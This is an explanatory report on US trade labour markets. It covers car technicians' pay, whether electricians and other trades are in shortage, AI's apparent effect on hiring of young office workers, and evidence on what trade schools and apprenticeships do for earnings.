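Employers usually own the lifts and diagnostic computers, but technicians typically buy their own hand tools. Hummel spent about $30,000 on a two-year degree and tens of thousands of dollars more on tools, including $800 torque wrenches that Ford requires. He often paid the tool sellers up to $200 a week. After a $200 payment, the new technician in the table would have $475 of the week's pay left before tax, or less than $12 for each hour at work.

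Technicians wait a long time for good pay. Hummel first earned more than $100,000 in 2022, after a decade at the dealership. Charlie Salino, who runs a garage in Brooklyn, told Marketplace that young technicians get stuck doing tyres, brakes and oil changes and feel that they aren't learning.

Departures in 2025 equalled 47% of all car technician jobs. The Bureau's projections imply that only about 8% of technicians leave the occupation each year, so most of those who left must have gone to another garage, filling one vacancy but leaving another. Retirement isn't unusually high either. TechForce found in 2022 that 3.5% of car technicians left the labour force each year, compared with 4.8% of all US workers.

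### Whether training or pay explains the vacancies

Employers say they can't find people because training takes so long. Farley says that working on a diesel pickup takes at least five years of training, and that the country doesn't have the trade schools to provide it. If so, higher pay can't end the shortage quickly. Craig Van Batenburg, who owned a garage for over 25 years, has heard about a mechanic shortage since the 1970s and argues in *Bridging the Technician Experience Gap* (2026) that only experienced mechanics are in short supply. The Ticker's *Help (Really) Wanted* (2026) reports that one group of dealers in Michigan employs 84 technicians, would hire 30 more immediately and is booked up to eight weeks ahead. This backlog is better evidence of a shortage than a job advertisement, because it shows that the work exists.

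Cars have also become more complex, which moves work to dealers. Salino couldn't fix a Mazda that kept failing to start, because it needed a software reset that required the dealer's tools. Software for a single make such as Audi can cost an independent garage $15,000 to $20,000, and Salino turns away an estimated $50,000 to $100,000 of work a year. Carscoops noted that Ford had issued at least 134 recalls by November 2025, which gave its dealers more work. Some of these dealers' vacancies may therefore reflect Ford's own problems more than a national shortage.

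Technicians who write to Automotive Fleet give pay as the main reason for leaving, and they blame the flat rate in particular. The job also has one of the highest injury rates of any occupation, and a flat-rate technician who is off work with a bad back earns nothing. Similar skills pay better in other trades. Median pay in May 2024 was $59,810 for heating and cooling mechanics and $63,500 for industrial machinery mechanics, roughly $10,000 and $14,000 more than for car technicians.

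Pay trends support the technicians' view. Over the past decade mechanics' wages rose 34% while repair prices rose 59%. Overall consumer prices rose by a little over a third, so the typical mechanic gained nothing after inflation. If dealers had been competing hard for technicians, wages would have risen faster. However, repair prices include parts, so not all of the difference was available for wages. The average could also hide rapid rises for the most experienced technicians.

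The two explanations are compatible, because low pay early on reduces the number of people who complete five years. Suppose 100 people start and 20% of those remaining leave the occupation each year. After five years, 33 would remain. If only 10% left each year, 59 would remain, or about 80% more experienced technicians from the same number of trainees. Extra places at trade schools would help much less if most of the new trainees also left.

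Poor pay for beginners therefore probably explains much of the shortage of experienced technicians. The flat rate is decades old, so it can't explain a sudden increase in vacancies, but it fits a complaint that employers have been making for fifty years. Dealers could test this explanation by guaranteeing beginners an hourly wage and supplying their tools. If those beginners left as often as other beginners, the case for Farley's emphasis on training would look much stronger. Robots can't yet do most repairs, so they can't fill the vacancies.

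### What electric vehicles change

Electric cars need less maintenance and repair, which the Bureau says may limit demand for technicians. These cars need no oil changes or spark plugs, and their brake pads wear more slowly because the motor does much of the braking. Most also lack the kind of gearbox that Hummel earns 14.6 hours for working on.

The Bureau still expects the number of car technicians to grow 4% by 2034, because there will be more vehicles on the road, owners are keeping them longer, and safety systems such as automatic braking need calibration. The average vehicle on US roads was a record 12.6 years old in 2024, so even a rapid switch in new car sales would take many years to reach most garages.

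The shift to electric cars may affect beginners first. Oil changes provide 12 of the new technician's 27 credited hours in the table, and much of the work left on an electric car involves high-voltage parts or electronic faults. Finding those faults takes experience, and under the flat rate it is often the worst-paid work in the garage. Electric cars could therefore reduce total repair work and still make experienced technicians harder to keep, unless dealers change how they pay for diagnosis.

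## Pay and employment in the trades and in office work since 2022

If a trade is short of workers, employers should outbid each other and its pay should rise faster than pay in other jobs. Car technicians' pay has not done so, and neither has pay in most other trades. In the official US figures, electricians' pay has grown more slowly than that of plumbers, welders, machinists or mechanics.

### Why a shortage should raise pay

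The relative-pay test for a labour shortage dates from the 1950s, when Americans feared they had too few engineers to keep up with the Soviet Union. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth describe an early example in *How to Define Labour Shortage*. David Blank and George Stigler studied trends in engineers' relative pay since 1929, found no evidence of a significant shortage, and concluded that the supply of engineers had outgrown demand.

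Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, studied the same engineers and explained how a shortage could last for years while pay rose. Employers take time to raise their offers. If demand keeps growing, the wage needed to end the shortage also rises, and actual pay stays below it.

Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics. For a single occupation, it needs four numbers:

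- *e* is how many more workers employers want each year at any given wage;
- *a* is how many extra workers each additional dollar of hourly pay attracts;
- *b* is how many fewer workers employers want for each additional dollar;
- *k* is how fast employers react, measured as the yearly rise in the hourly wage for each missing worker.

If supply and demand start equal, the shortage grows towards *e* ÷ (*k* × (*a* + *b*)) workers, and the yearly rise in the hourly wage grows towards *e* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

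In the hypothetical town where electricians earned $30 an hour, each extra dollar attracted three more electricians and reduced the number employers wanted by two. Suppose employers there want ten more electricians each year at any given wage, and the hourly wage rises 10 cents a year for each one missing. The shortage settles at 20 electricians, with pay rising $2 a year but staying $4 below the level that would end the shortage. If the wage rises only 5 cents a year for each missing electrician, the shortage settles at 40 and pay stays $8 too low, but pay still ends up rising $2 a year.

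So slow employers make a shortage larger, but they only delay wage growth and don't lower its final pace, because *k* isn't in the second formula. After three years, wage growth would have reached 78% of its final pace in the first case and 53% in the second. Arrow and Capron's account can therefore explain a few years of disappointing pay after demand takes off, but it can't easily explain ten.

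Arrow also considered occupations whose workers can do each other's jobs. When demand grows in one, pay usually rises in the others too, even if demand there hasn't grown. A data centre boom should therefore raise pay for electricians who wire houses, since their employers have to stop them leaving for data centre work.

### Cappelli's argument about employers

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, thinks many employers who complain about skills are really complaining about wages. In *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches*, Cappelli (2015) reviewed the evidence for the whole US labour force and found little support for a general shortage of skills. In his view, many employers want someone who can already do the exact job, offer too little to attract such people, and refuse to train anyone who falls slightly short.

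Refusing to train apprentices can make sense for an individual firm. Suppose an apprentice costs a contractor $15,000 more than the apprentice's work brings in during training, and afterward brings in $10,000 a year more than the contractor pays. The contractor breaks even only if the apprentice stays for a year and a half after training. If a rival hires the apprentice away as soon as training ends, the contractor loses $15,000 and the rival gets a trained electrician without paying for the training. If all contractors reason this way, they will train too few people and then report a shortage of trained workers.

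Cappelli's evidence has the same weakness as Weaver and Osterman's factory survey, because both come from the years of high unemployment after the 2008 recession. Evidence about the whole labour force may also miss a shortage in one trade. But the argument's prediction about pay is easy to check.

### What happened to pay in five trades

The first column of this table comes from the Bureau's *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Consumer prices rose about 32% between the two dates.

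| | Median pay, May 2015 | Median pay, May 2024 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $51,880 | $62,350 | +20% | −9% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $50,620 | $62,970 | +24% | −6% |
| Car technicians | $37,850 | $49,670 | +31% | −1% |
| Welders | $38,150 | $51,000 | +34% | +1% |
| Machinists | $40,550 | $56,150 | +38% | +5% |
| All workers | $36,200 | $49,500 | +37% | +4% |

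Only machinists' pay kept up with the typical worker's. Electricians earned 43% more than the median worker in 2015. By May 2024 they earned 26% more, according to *Electricians salary*, a web page that reproduces Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. A year later they earned about 24% more. Over that year, electricians' median pay rose only 1.3%, to $63,190, the Bureau's latest figure, while the median for all workers rose 3%.

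Between May 2022 and May 2024, prices rose a little over 7%. Pay rose about 7% for welders and for workers in general, 6% for car technicians, 5% for plumbers and 3.5% for electricians. Machinists' pay rose much faster than prices. That fits the growing number of unfilled jobs in durable goods factories, and it makes machinists the most likely of these five trades to have a real shortage.

The typical worker's pay is a demanding benchmark, because wages for the lowest-paid rose unusually fast after the pandemic. Over the ten years to May 2025, median pay rose 22% for electricians, 25% for accountants and 30% for human resources specialists, while prices rose 35%. Electricians' pay rose slightly less than accountants', but it should have risen considerably more if electricians had been in short supply for most of that decade.

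The number of electricians has also grown quickly, from roughly 590,000 employees in 2015 to 757,220 in 2025. This is an increase of more than a quarter, compared with 13% for all jobs. When an occupation grows this fast while its relative pay falls, the most likely explanation is that the supply of workers grew faster than demand, as Blank and Stigler concluded about engineers.

An influx of apprentices could produce the same figures by lowering typical pay. Suppose a firm has nine qualified electricians on $35 an hour and one apprentice on $20, for an average of $33.50. If it raises the electricians to $37 and hires two more apprentices on $20, the average falls to $32.75 although nobody's pay has gone down. But pay has grown just as slowly among the best-paid electricians, who don't include apprentices. The threshold for the best-paid tenth rose from about $88,000 in 2015 to $106,030 in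 2024, also an increase of about 20%.

### Data centres and electricians

Demand from data centres may be too recent to show in these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics built the May 2025 estimates from six rounds of survey replies going back to November 2022. It adjusts the older replies for wage growth, but a sudden rise in one trade could still appear late in the estimates. By September 2026, pay in construction as a whole was rising faster than in the rest of the economy, so the trend may have turned.

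The survey also leaves out overtime, which matters a lot on projects with tight deadlines. If an electrician earns $40 an hour and works 60 hours a week, with time and a half after the first 40, the survey records the pay as $83,200 a year, but the electrician makes $145,600 over 52 such weeks. Overtime is one reason six-figure salaries in the news can be accurate while official pay figures hardly move. General Motors' chief executive, for example, told Fore's magazine that a technician could make $80,000 to $90,000, or more depending on hours. Extra hours are a sign that employers are busy, but the electrician in this example earns more by working 50% longer, without any increase in the base hourly rate.

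Contractors report pressure on pay. *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) describes a summer survey by the Associated General Contractors of America in which 28% of firms had worked on a data centre in the past year. Of these, 58% said such projects increased competition for skilled workers and 49% said they added to wage pressure. Contractors found electricians the hardest construction workers to hire, followed by heating and cooling technicians, pipefitters and welders.

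Electricians' median pay showed no sign of this by May 2025. *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), a compilation of official data by the staffing firm Amtec, reports that pay for all construction and extraction workers rose 2.0% over the previous year. That is more than electricians got, and Amtec found the growth concentrated in management and some non-electrical trades.

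Regional figures don't show whether data centre construction has raised electricians' pay either. Texas and Georgia have two of the country's busiest data centre markets, but Mappr lists median pay for electricians in 2025 as $58,570 in Texas and $58,320 in Georgia, both below the national median. Oregon and Washington also have many data centres and pay electricians the most, according to EC&M, but the top five states were mostly the same a year earlier. These figures are pay levels, which reflect living costs and union strength as well as demand. A proper test would compare growth in pay, including overtime, in counties around large projects with growth in similar counties elsewhere.

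### Whether anything excuses slow wage growth

Macrina Wilkins of the Associated General Contractors told Green that contractors can't solve the problem by paying more, because higher pay only moves the same electricians from one employer to another. This is right for a project that starts next month, because nobody can train an electrician by then. But a shortage raises pay because firms have to outbid each other for the same workers. Wilkins's argument explains why higher pay might fail to fill the jobs, but not why pay would stay low.

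Fixed contracts are a better explanation for why pay might respond slowly to a shortage. A contractor who agreed a price for a building two years ago can't raise it when electricians become more expensive, and may finish late rather than pay more and lose money. Union agreements also often fix pay for several years. Köllő and colleagues note that Arrow and Capron linked slow reactions to long-term contracts. But contracts end, and contractors include higher wages in their next bids. Only about one in ten US construction workers belongs to a union, though the share is much higher among electricians. Contracts can explain a lag of two or three years, so they could account for slow pay growth during the data centre boom but not during the decade before it.

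An employer with few local competitors may have vacancies for years without raising pay. Suppose a factory employs ten electricians at $30 an hour and could attract an eleventh for $32. If it has to pay everyone the same, hiring the eleventh adds $52 an hour to its wage bill, $32 for the new electrician and $2 for each of the other ten. If an electrician's work is worth $45 an hour to the factory, it would hire another at $30 but won't raise the wage to get one, so the job stays open and the manager reports a shortage.

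This probably describes some factories in small towns better than it describes electrical contractors in a large city, where workers have many employers to choose from. It is also a version of Cappelli's point, because the factory could fill the job but chooses not to pay enough to do so.

Licensing is the weakest explanation for a shortage without rapidly rising pay, since a rule that keeps people out of a trade should push pay up. In Arrow's formula, a trade that is hard to enter has a small *a*, which makes wages rise faster. Licences could well cause a lasting shortage of electricians, but their pay would also rise rapidly.

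The pay figures are therefore evidence against a long-running national shortage of electricians or plumbers, but they are consistent with a recent shortage around data centres. They could also miss shortages of workers with particular skills, such as electricians who can commission a large power system, because the Bureau puts them in the same category as electricians who fit sockets.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

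Office work has changed most for people who are just starting out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. The study follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, mainly using Eloundou's scores, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

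Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. That left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had also grown 10%. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew about 6%.

Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, so the change would not have been visible from wages alone.

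Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mainly used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, but it didn't fall in the same way where they mainly used it for help. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously affect the two kinds of job differently.

The 10% growth figure for less exposed jobs covers cleaning and health care as well as manual work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues give no separate result for electricians or welders. Employment of young people grew in about 60% of the least exposed occupations, compared with about 30% of the most exposed. Choosing a job with low exposure to AI therefore improved a young person's chance of entering a growing occupation but didn't guarantee it.

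A comparison of occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees provides slightly more direct evidence. Employment grew in the occupations least exposed to AI and shrank in the most exposed, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. The exposed jobs include bank tellers and filing clerks. The result suggests that office jobs without a degree requirement are a riskier alternative to a trade than office jobs in general.

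### Other explanations for the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed the fall in hiring on interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But construction is among the industries that high interest rates hurt most, so the rise should have narrowed the gap between building workers and office workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the fall in the group most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, stayed at about 18 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may not reflect how the recent rise affected software firms.

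Over-hiring explains part of the decline. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned the gap to its level of 2018 and 2019, and the other 17 or so took it below that level. The decline also continued for more than three years, longer than one would expect if firms were only correcting over-hiring from 2021.

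Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the estimate from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt recent graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these explanations.

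At ADP's clients, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it fell only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the survey is weighted may explain some of the difference. The safest conclusion is that young people have had trouble getting into business and technology jobs, but that the 19% figure doesn't apply to the whole economy.

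### Missing office jobs and extra building jobs

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on white-collar workers of all ages. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would have produced. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment had grown by 4.4 million. As in the ADP records, the decline came from a lack of hiring rather than a wave of layoffs.

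The 1.5 million missing jobs are measured against a trend, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count. If there are 60 million white-collar jobs and their natural growth has slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year since early 2020, the slowdown would account for about 1.2 million of the missing jobs. Growth could easily slow that much because the population is ageing or firms had computerised their offices earlier. The report names AI as one possible cause.

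Goldman Sachs estimates that data centre construction accounts for 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is a little under 4% of US construction employment and more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The comparison makes AI's effect on jobs look better than it is, because it leaves out office workers whom firms never hired. Some of the 319,000 would probably have been building houses if the housing market had been stronger, and many are labourers or managers rather than skilled tradespeople.

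Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no visible fall in total employment. This is close to the American pattern.

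Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report on the site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed ones. If young Canadians are struggling to get both kinds of job, a weak economy is a simpler explanation than AI, and manual work didn't protect them.

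The building boom also complicates the American comparison. Growth in the jobs less exposed to AI accounts for nearly half of the 21-point difference between the two groups of young workers. Without that growth, the shortfall would be 11% instead of 19%. Some of the growth probably comes from building data centres rather than from any protection against AI.

Repair trades would make a cleaner comparison, because plumbers who fix leaks and mechanics who replace brakes gain little from data centres, and AI can't yet do their manual work. If young people's employment in these jobs kept growing after data centre construction slowed, while junior office jobs continued to disappear, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to the building boom.

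## What studies of trade schools and apprenticeships found

Trade schools often advertise what their graduates earn, but some of those graduates would have earned nearly as much without the training. To measure a school's effect on earnings, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have earned if they hadn't gone.

### Why graduates' pay is a poor measure

In a hypothetical town, 100 people apply to a welding school with 50 places. Half of them are reliable and good with their hands, and would earn $45,000 a year without the course. The other half would earn $35,000. The course adds $2,000 to anyone's pay. If the school picks the stronger half, its graduates earn $47,000 and the people it turned down earn $35,000. The course accounts for only $2,000 of that $12,000 gap.

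If the school instead admits applicants by lottery, both groups contain roughly the same mix of people. The graduates then earn $42,000 on average and the others $40,000, so the $2,000 gap is the true effect of attending.

Few schools hold lotteries, but some admit everyone who reaches a cut-off score. If the cut-off is 70, applicants who score 70 are much like those who score 69, so comparing the two groups is almost as good as a lottery. Because some people who pass go elsewhere and some who fail get in later, researchers divide the jump in earnings at the cut-off by the jump in attendance. If applicants just above the cut-off earn $1,000 more and are 50 percentage points more likely to attend, attending raises earnings by $2,000. This method, called regression discontinuity, gives the effect on applicants near the cut-off, which may differ from the effect on the strongest applicants.

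Without a lottery or a cut-off, researchers usually compare trainees with people outside the programme who have the same age, education and past earnings. This matched comparison is weaker because official records don't show who turns up on time or enjoys practical work.

### Technical high schools in Connecticut

The best American evidence on schools that teach trades comes from Connecticut. In *The Effects of Career and Technical Education*, Brunner, Dougherty and Ross (2021) studied 16 public high schools where every student takes vocational courses as well as the usual academic ones. Their data covered about 57,000 applications from eighth graders between 2006 and 2013. The schools scored applicants on test results, grades and attendance, and later also on activities and a written statement.

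Nobody had recorded the cut-offs, so the researchers estimated one for each school and year by finding the score at which acceptance letters suddenly became common. Scoring just above the cut-off raised the chance of attending by 58 percentage points for boys and 52 for girls.

For boys, attending a technical school had these effects:

- They were 10 points more likely to finish high school, compared with a rate of about 80% for similar boys who didn't attend.
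- Their earnings were 32% higher per quarter, or very roughly $7,000 a year. The researchers could follow them in the labour market for between one and a half and eight and a half years.
- They spent half a semester less in college at first, but this difference had mostly gone by the age of 23.

For girls, the effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most likely reason is that girls chose different courses. In 2019, 73% of the boys were in programmes such as carpentry, plumbing, electrical work, welding and car repair, compared with 33% of the girls. About half of the girls studied subjects such as cooking, hairdressing, child care, health or tourism.

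A later paper by the same researchers, *Industry Choice and within Industry Earnings Effects of Career and Technical Education* (Brunner, Dougherty and Ross, 2022), supports this explanation. It found that admission moved boys into better-paid industries much more than it moved girls. In manufacturing and construction, girls' earnings gains were similar to boys', and sometimes larger. These results don't establish that any girl who switched from hairdressing to welding would gain 32%, because the data don't record which programme each student took, and the few women who go into construction may be unusually determined.

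Brunner and colleagues think that boys gained partly because they learned more in general, not just a trade. Boys' tenth-grade test scores rose by 18% of a standard deviation, and their attendance improved by nearly two points. But the researchers estimate that better scores, attendance and graduation rates together account for a rise in earnings of only about 6%, less than a fifth of the total gain.

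The earlier paper's other evidence is that less than a third of the gain came from working in different industries. This doesn't rule out trade skills as an explanation, because an electrician and a labourer on the same building site can both count as construction workers. The later paper found that jobs in industries closely matched to the schools' programmes explained a substantial part of boys' gains in manufacturing and construction, which makes trade skills look more important.

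The schools were also well funded and had more applicants than places. Funding alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because they weren't larger for students whose alternative was a school with less money. But a state that quickly opened dozens of new technical schools might struggle to find teachers as good as Connecticut's.

The Career Academies trial had a stronger design but covered fewer trades. Career academies are small programmes within ordinary high schools, each focused on a field such as health care, finance or electronics. Nine of them chose among 1,400 applicants by lottery. Kemple and Willner (2008) found that, eight years after they were due to leave school, applicants who had won a place earned 11% more than those who had not, although they were no more likely to have graduated. A follow-up by Page found that all the effects were among young men. The trial shows that employers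 will pay more for some kinds of vocational schooling, but it provides little evidence about trades such as plumbing.

### Whether the advantage lasts

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2017) tested whether the early gain from vocational training could turn into a loss if the trade changes. They argue that this training gets people into work quickly because it teaches a particular job, but leaves them less able to adapt when technology makes those skills less valuable.

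One study used a survey of adults in 11 countries to compare the employment of people with vocational and general education at different ages. Those with vocational education were more likely to have a job when young but less likely when older. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany and Denmark.

The survey covered each person only once, so the researchers were comparing young people with older people from a different generation. If academic schools had become less selective over time, the younger vocational group would look better by comparison even if nobody's skills had gone out of date. Manual workers may also stop work earlier because of injuries. Hanushek and colleagues partly answered the objection about injuries with German and Austrian data, which showed the same pattern within groups of similar occupations.

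Studies with better comparison groups have so far found longer-lasting gains. In Connecticut, boys' earnings gain was 43% up to age 22 and 33% from age 23. Brunner and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to time spent in college, since boys who went to ordinary schools were more often still studying in the early years. They also cite studies from Finland and Norway that found benefits for men in their thirties.

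In the Finnish study, Silliman and Virtanen used admission cut-offs and found that vocational students were no more likely to end up in jobs at risk of automation. In the Norwegian study, Bertrand, Mogstad and Mountjoy examined a reform that added more academic content to vocational courses and made it easier to go on to college. Their study is therefore better evidence for broad vocational courses than for narrow ones.

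None of these studies followed people into their fifties, when Hanushek and colleagues would expect the worst losses. But money earned earlier is worth more because it can be invested. If vocational training raised a worker's earnings by $3,000 a year between the ages of 20 and 40 and lowered them by $3,000 a year between 45 and 65, the worker could invest each gain for 25 years before the matching loss. At an interest rate of 3%, the gains would be worth about twice as much as the losses.

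The survey dates from the 1990s. By then, older workers had lived through the arrival of computers, which mostly helped people in jobs that needed a general education. If AI changes office work faster than it changes the trades, people with a general education may be the ones who have to adapt in middle age. The theory of Hanushek and colleagues could then be right even though the advice usually drawn from it for young people was wrong.

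### Certificates from colleges

Adults more often learn a trade at a community college, a public college that offers courses of up to two years. *Career Technical Education and Labor Market Outcomes* (Stevens, Kurlaender and Grosz, 2019) compared Californian students' earnings before and after their courses, adjusting for each student's existing earnings trend. Vocational certificates and degrees raised earnings by between 14% and 45%. The largest gains were in health care. Gains in other fields, including the trades, were between 15% and 23%.

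People who have lost a job seem to gain less. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) matched unemployed workers in Ohio who enrolled in a course with similar workers who didn't. In the third and fourth years after enrolling, those who had gone to a technical centre earned 10% more, or $516 a quarter, while those who had gone to a community college earned 6% more, or $336. Technical centres offer more intensive job training, and far more of their students leave with a qualification. Half of the technical centre students had worked in manufacturing, compared with a quarter of the community college students, so some of the difference may come from who enrolled.

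Results also depend on who runs the school. Many private trade schools are run for profit, and these usually charge much more than public colleges. In *Gainfully Employed?*, Cellini and Turner (2019) used tax records for over a million students to compare certificate students at for-profit schools with similar students at public colleges. Those from for-profit schools were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a job afterwards, and those who did have one earned 11% less. The comparison covers many kinds of certificate, so a particular welding school might do much better. But since for-profit students usually pay more and earned less on average, the school should have to show that its own students do better.

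### Short courses

The US Department of Education has tested whether paying for short courses helps. Pell Grants help students from low-income families pay for college, but they normally don't cover people who already have a bachelor's degree or courses shorter than 15 weeks. *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated two experiments that relaxed these rules between 2012 and 2017. One offered grants to people with bachelor's degrees for short job training. The other offered them for courses as short as eight weeks, according to IES, the department's research institute. A lottery decided who got an offer.

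IES's *Evaluation of Pell Grant Experiments Under the Experimental Sites Initiative* reports that Pell Grant offers led more people to enroll and more to finish, but did not raise employment or earnings in the medium to long term.

The experiments are much better evidence against large gains from offering grants than against modest gains from taking a course. If an offer makes people 10 percentage points more likely to finish a course, and finishing adds $2,000 a year to their pay, the average person with an offer earns only $200 more a year. With 1,000 people in each group and earnings that typically vary by $20,000, chance alone will often produce a gap of $900 between the groups, so the researchers could easily miss the $200.

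CC Daily's *Study: Modest earnings gains from short-term training* (2025) describes research on adults who took job-related courses without college credit at Texas's public two-year colleges between 2011 and 2014. Their earnings rose modestly and gradually, levelling off one to two years after the training, and the size of the gain was linked to the length of the course. The findings are relevant outside Texas because Congress has since opened Pell Grants to some short courses.

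Neither result is specific to the trades. A short course can prepare someone to drive a lorry or start as a welder's helper, but it can't replace four years of learning to wire buildings, so a disappointing result for short courses isn't evidence against apprenticeships.

### Training tied to an industry

Some job programmes have done much better than the Pell experiments. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of training that prepares low-wage workers for a particular industry. These programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, and the gains persisted.

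One of the trials, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013 through four organisations in Tulsa, New York and north-east Ohio (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). Some of its effects were still growing after three years.

A typical programme has several stages:

1. Staff screen applicants to find people who are likely to finish the course and do the job.
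2. The programme teaches them the work, along with habits such as punctuality and dealing with colleagues.
3. Staff help with practical problems during the training, and with finding a job afterwards.

In a trial, the programme screens applicants before a lottery decides who gets a place. Winners and losers are therefore similar on average, so the screening can't create a false gain. But the results apply only to people who pass the screening, and a public programme that had to accept everyone might achieve much less.

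Screening may also help by making employers trust the programme, because a contractor who has hired three good people from a course has a reason to interview a fourth. Hendra, Schaberg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Two-Year Impacts of a Sectorial Training Program for Low-Income Individuals* that the designers of WorkAdvance thought staff could give the right guidance only if they knew the employers in an industry well. This is plausible, but the trial tested the whole package and did not include a version without screening or employer links, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed.

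Trainees in the trial earned more mainly because they got into better-paid industries and occupations, not just because more of them had jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues also stress that the programmes taught certified skills that workers could take to another firm. Employers tend to provide too little training of this kind because they fear losing the trained workers to rivals.

Much of this evidence comes from outside the trades. In WorkAdvance, the organisation whose trainees gained most taught computing in New York, while others prepared people for transport, health care, manufacturing or environmental clean-up. If the gains come from entering a better-paid industry, training low-wage workers as electricians should work well too, as long as contractors hire them. But this training would take longer and cost more than most of the courses in these trials.

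### How many apprentices finish

A registered apprenticeship combines paid work with classroom instruction under a programme approved by the US government or a state. Trainees earn a wage from the first day, which is an advantage over a college course. The most obvious weakness of apprenticeships is that many trainees leave before finishing.

Social Finance's *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention* reports that 46.8% of the about 167,000 people who started a registered apprenticeship in 2017 completed it within six years. Electricians seem to do better. AIR's *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (2024) reports that 32% of apprentices training to wire buildings did not complete their apprenticeship. In Wisconsin, 37% of the construction apprentices who started in 2020 and 34% of those who started in 2021 had cancelled by January 2026, according to Wisconsin DWD's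 *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Committee* (2026).

Completion rates can mislead when many apprentices are still training. The American Apprenticeship Initiative, a $175 million federal programme that began in 2015, mostly supported apprenticeships outside construction. Walton, Gardiner and Barnow (2022), in *Expanding Apprenticeship to New Sectors and Populations*, surveyed 2,600 of its apprentices an average of 2.7 years after they started. By then, 47% had finished, 33% were still enrolled and 15% had left early, most often because of personal or family problems.

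Dropping out greatly reduces the earnings gain from an apprenticeship. *Did Apprentices Achieve Faster Earnings Growth Than Comparable Workers?* (Katz, Lerman and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of 21,426 apprentices in ten states by Reed and colleagues (2012). The study estimated that apprentices who completed their programme would earn $240,037 more over their lifetimes than similar people outside it. For everyone who started, including those who dropped out, the figure was $98,718. The lower figure is the better guide for someone deciding whether to begin an apprenticeship, unless they have good reason to think they will finish.

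### What apprentices earn

Reed and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on trade apprenticeships, because about two-thirds of registered apprenticeships at the time were in construction. They compared apprentices with people who were accepted into a programme but did not take part. Six years after starting, the apprentices earned $6,595 more a year.

Hollenbeck and Huang (2016) found a much larger gain in Washington State, $3,715 a quarter or nearly $15,000 a year. They compared apprentices with people of similar characteristics and past earnings who had gone to public employment offices. Wages and trades differ between states, but the comparison group probably explains some of the gap between the two estimates. People accepted by an apprenticeship programme are more like apprentices than people looking for work at an employment office are, so the smaller estimate is safer.

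Walton and colleagues found that apprentices in the American Apprenticeship Initiative saw their annual earnings rise by 49%, from $35,408 in the year before they started to $52,876 about a year after they were due to finish. The rise was 126% for people new to the employer and 17% for those who already worked there. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the rise was due to the apprenticeships. They also leave out programmes due to end after September 2019, which excludes many of the long apprenticeships typical of the building trades.

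Batia Katz and colleagues compared the rise with average earnings for workers of the same age, sex, race, education and state. The table gives the growth in quarterly earnings from a year before the apprenticeship began to two and a half years after.

| Field | Apprentices | Comparable workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | +95% | +15% |
| Health care | +82% | +21% |
| Construction | +39% | +16% |
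| Manufacturing | +27% | +16% |

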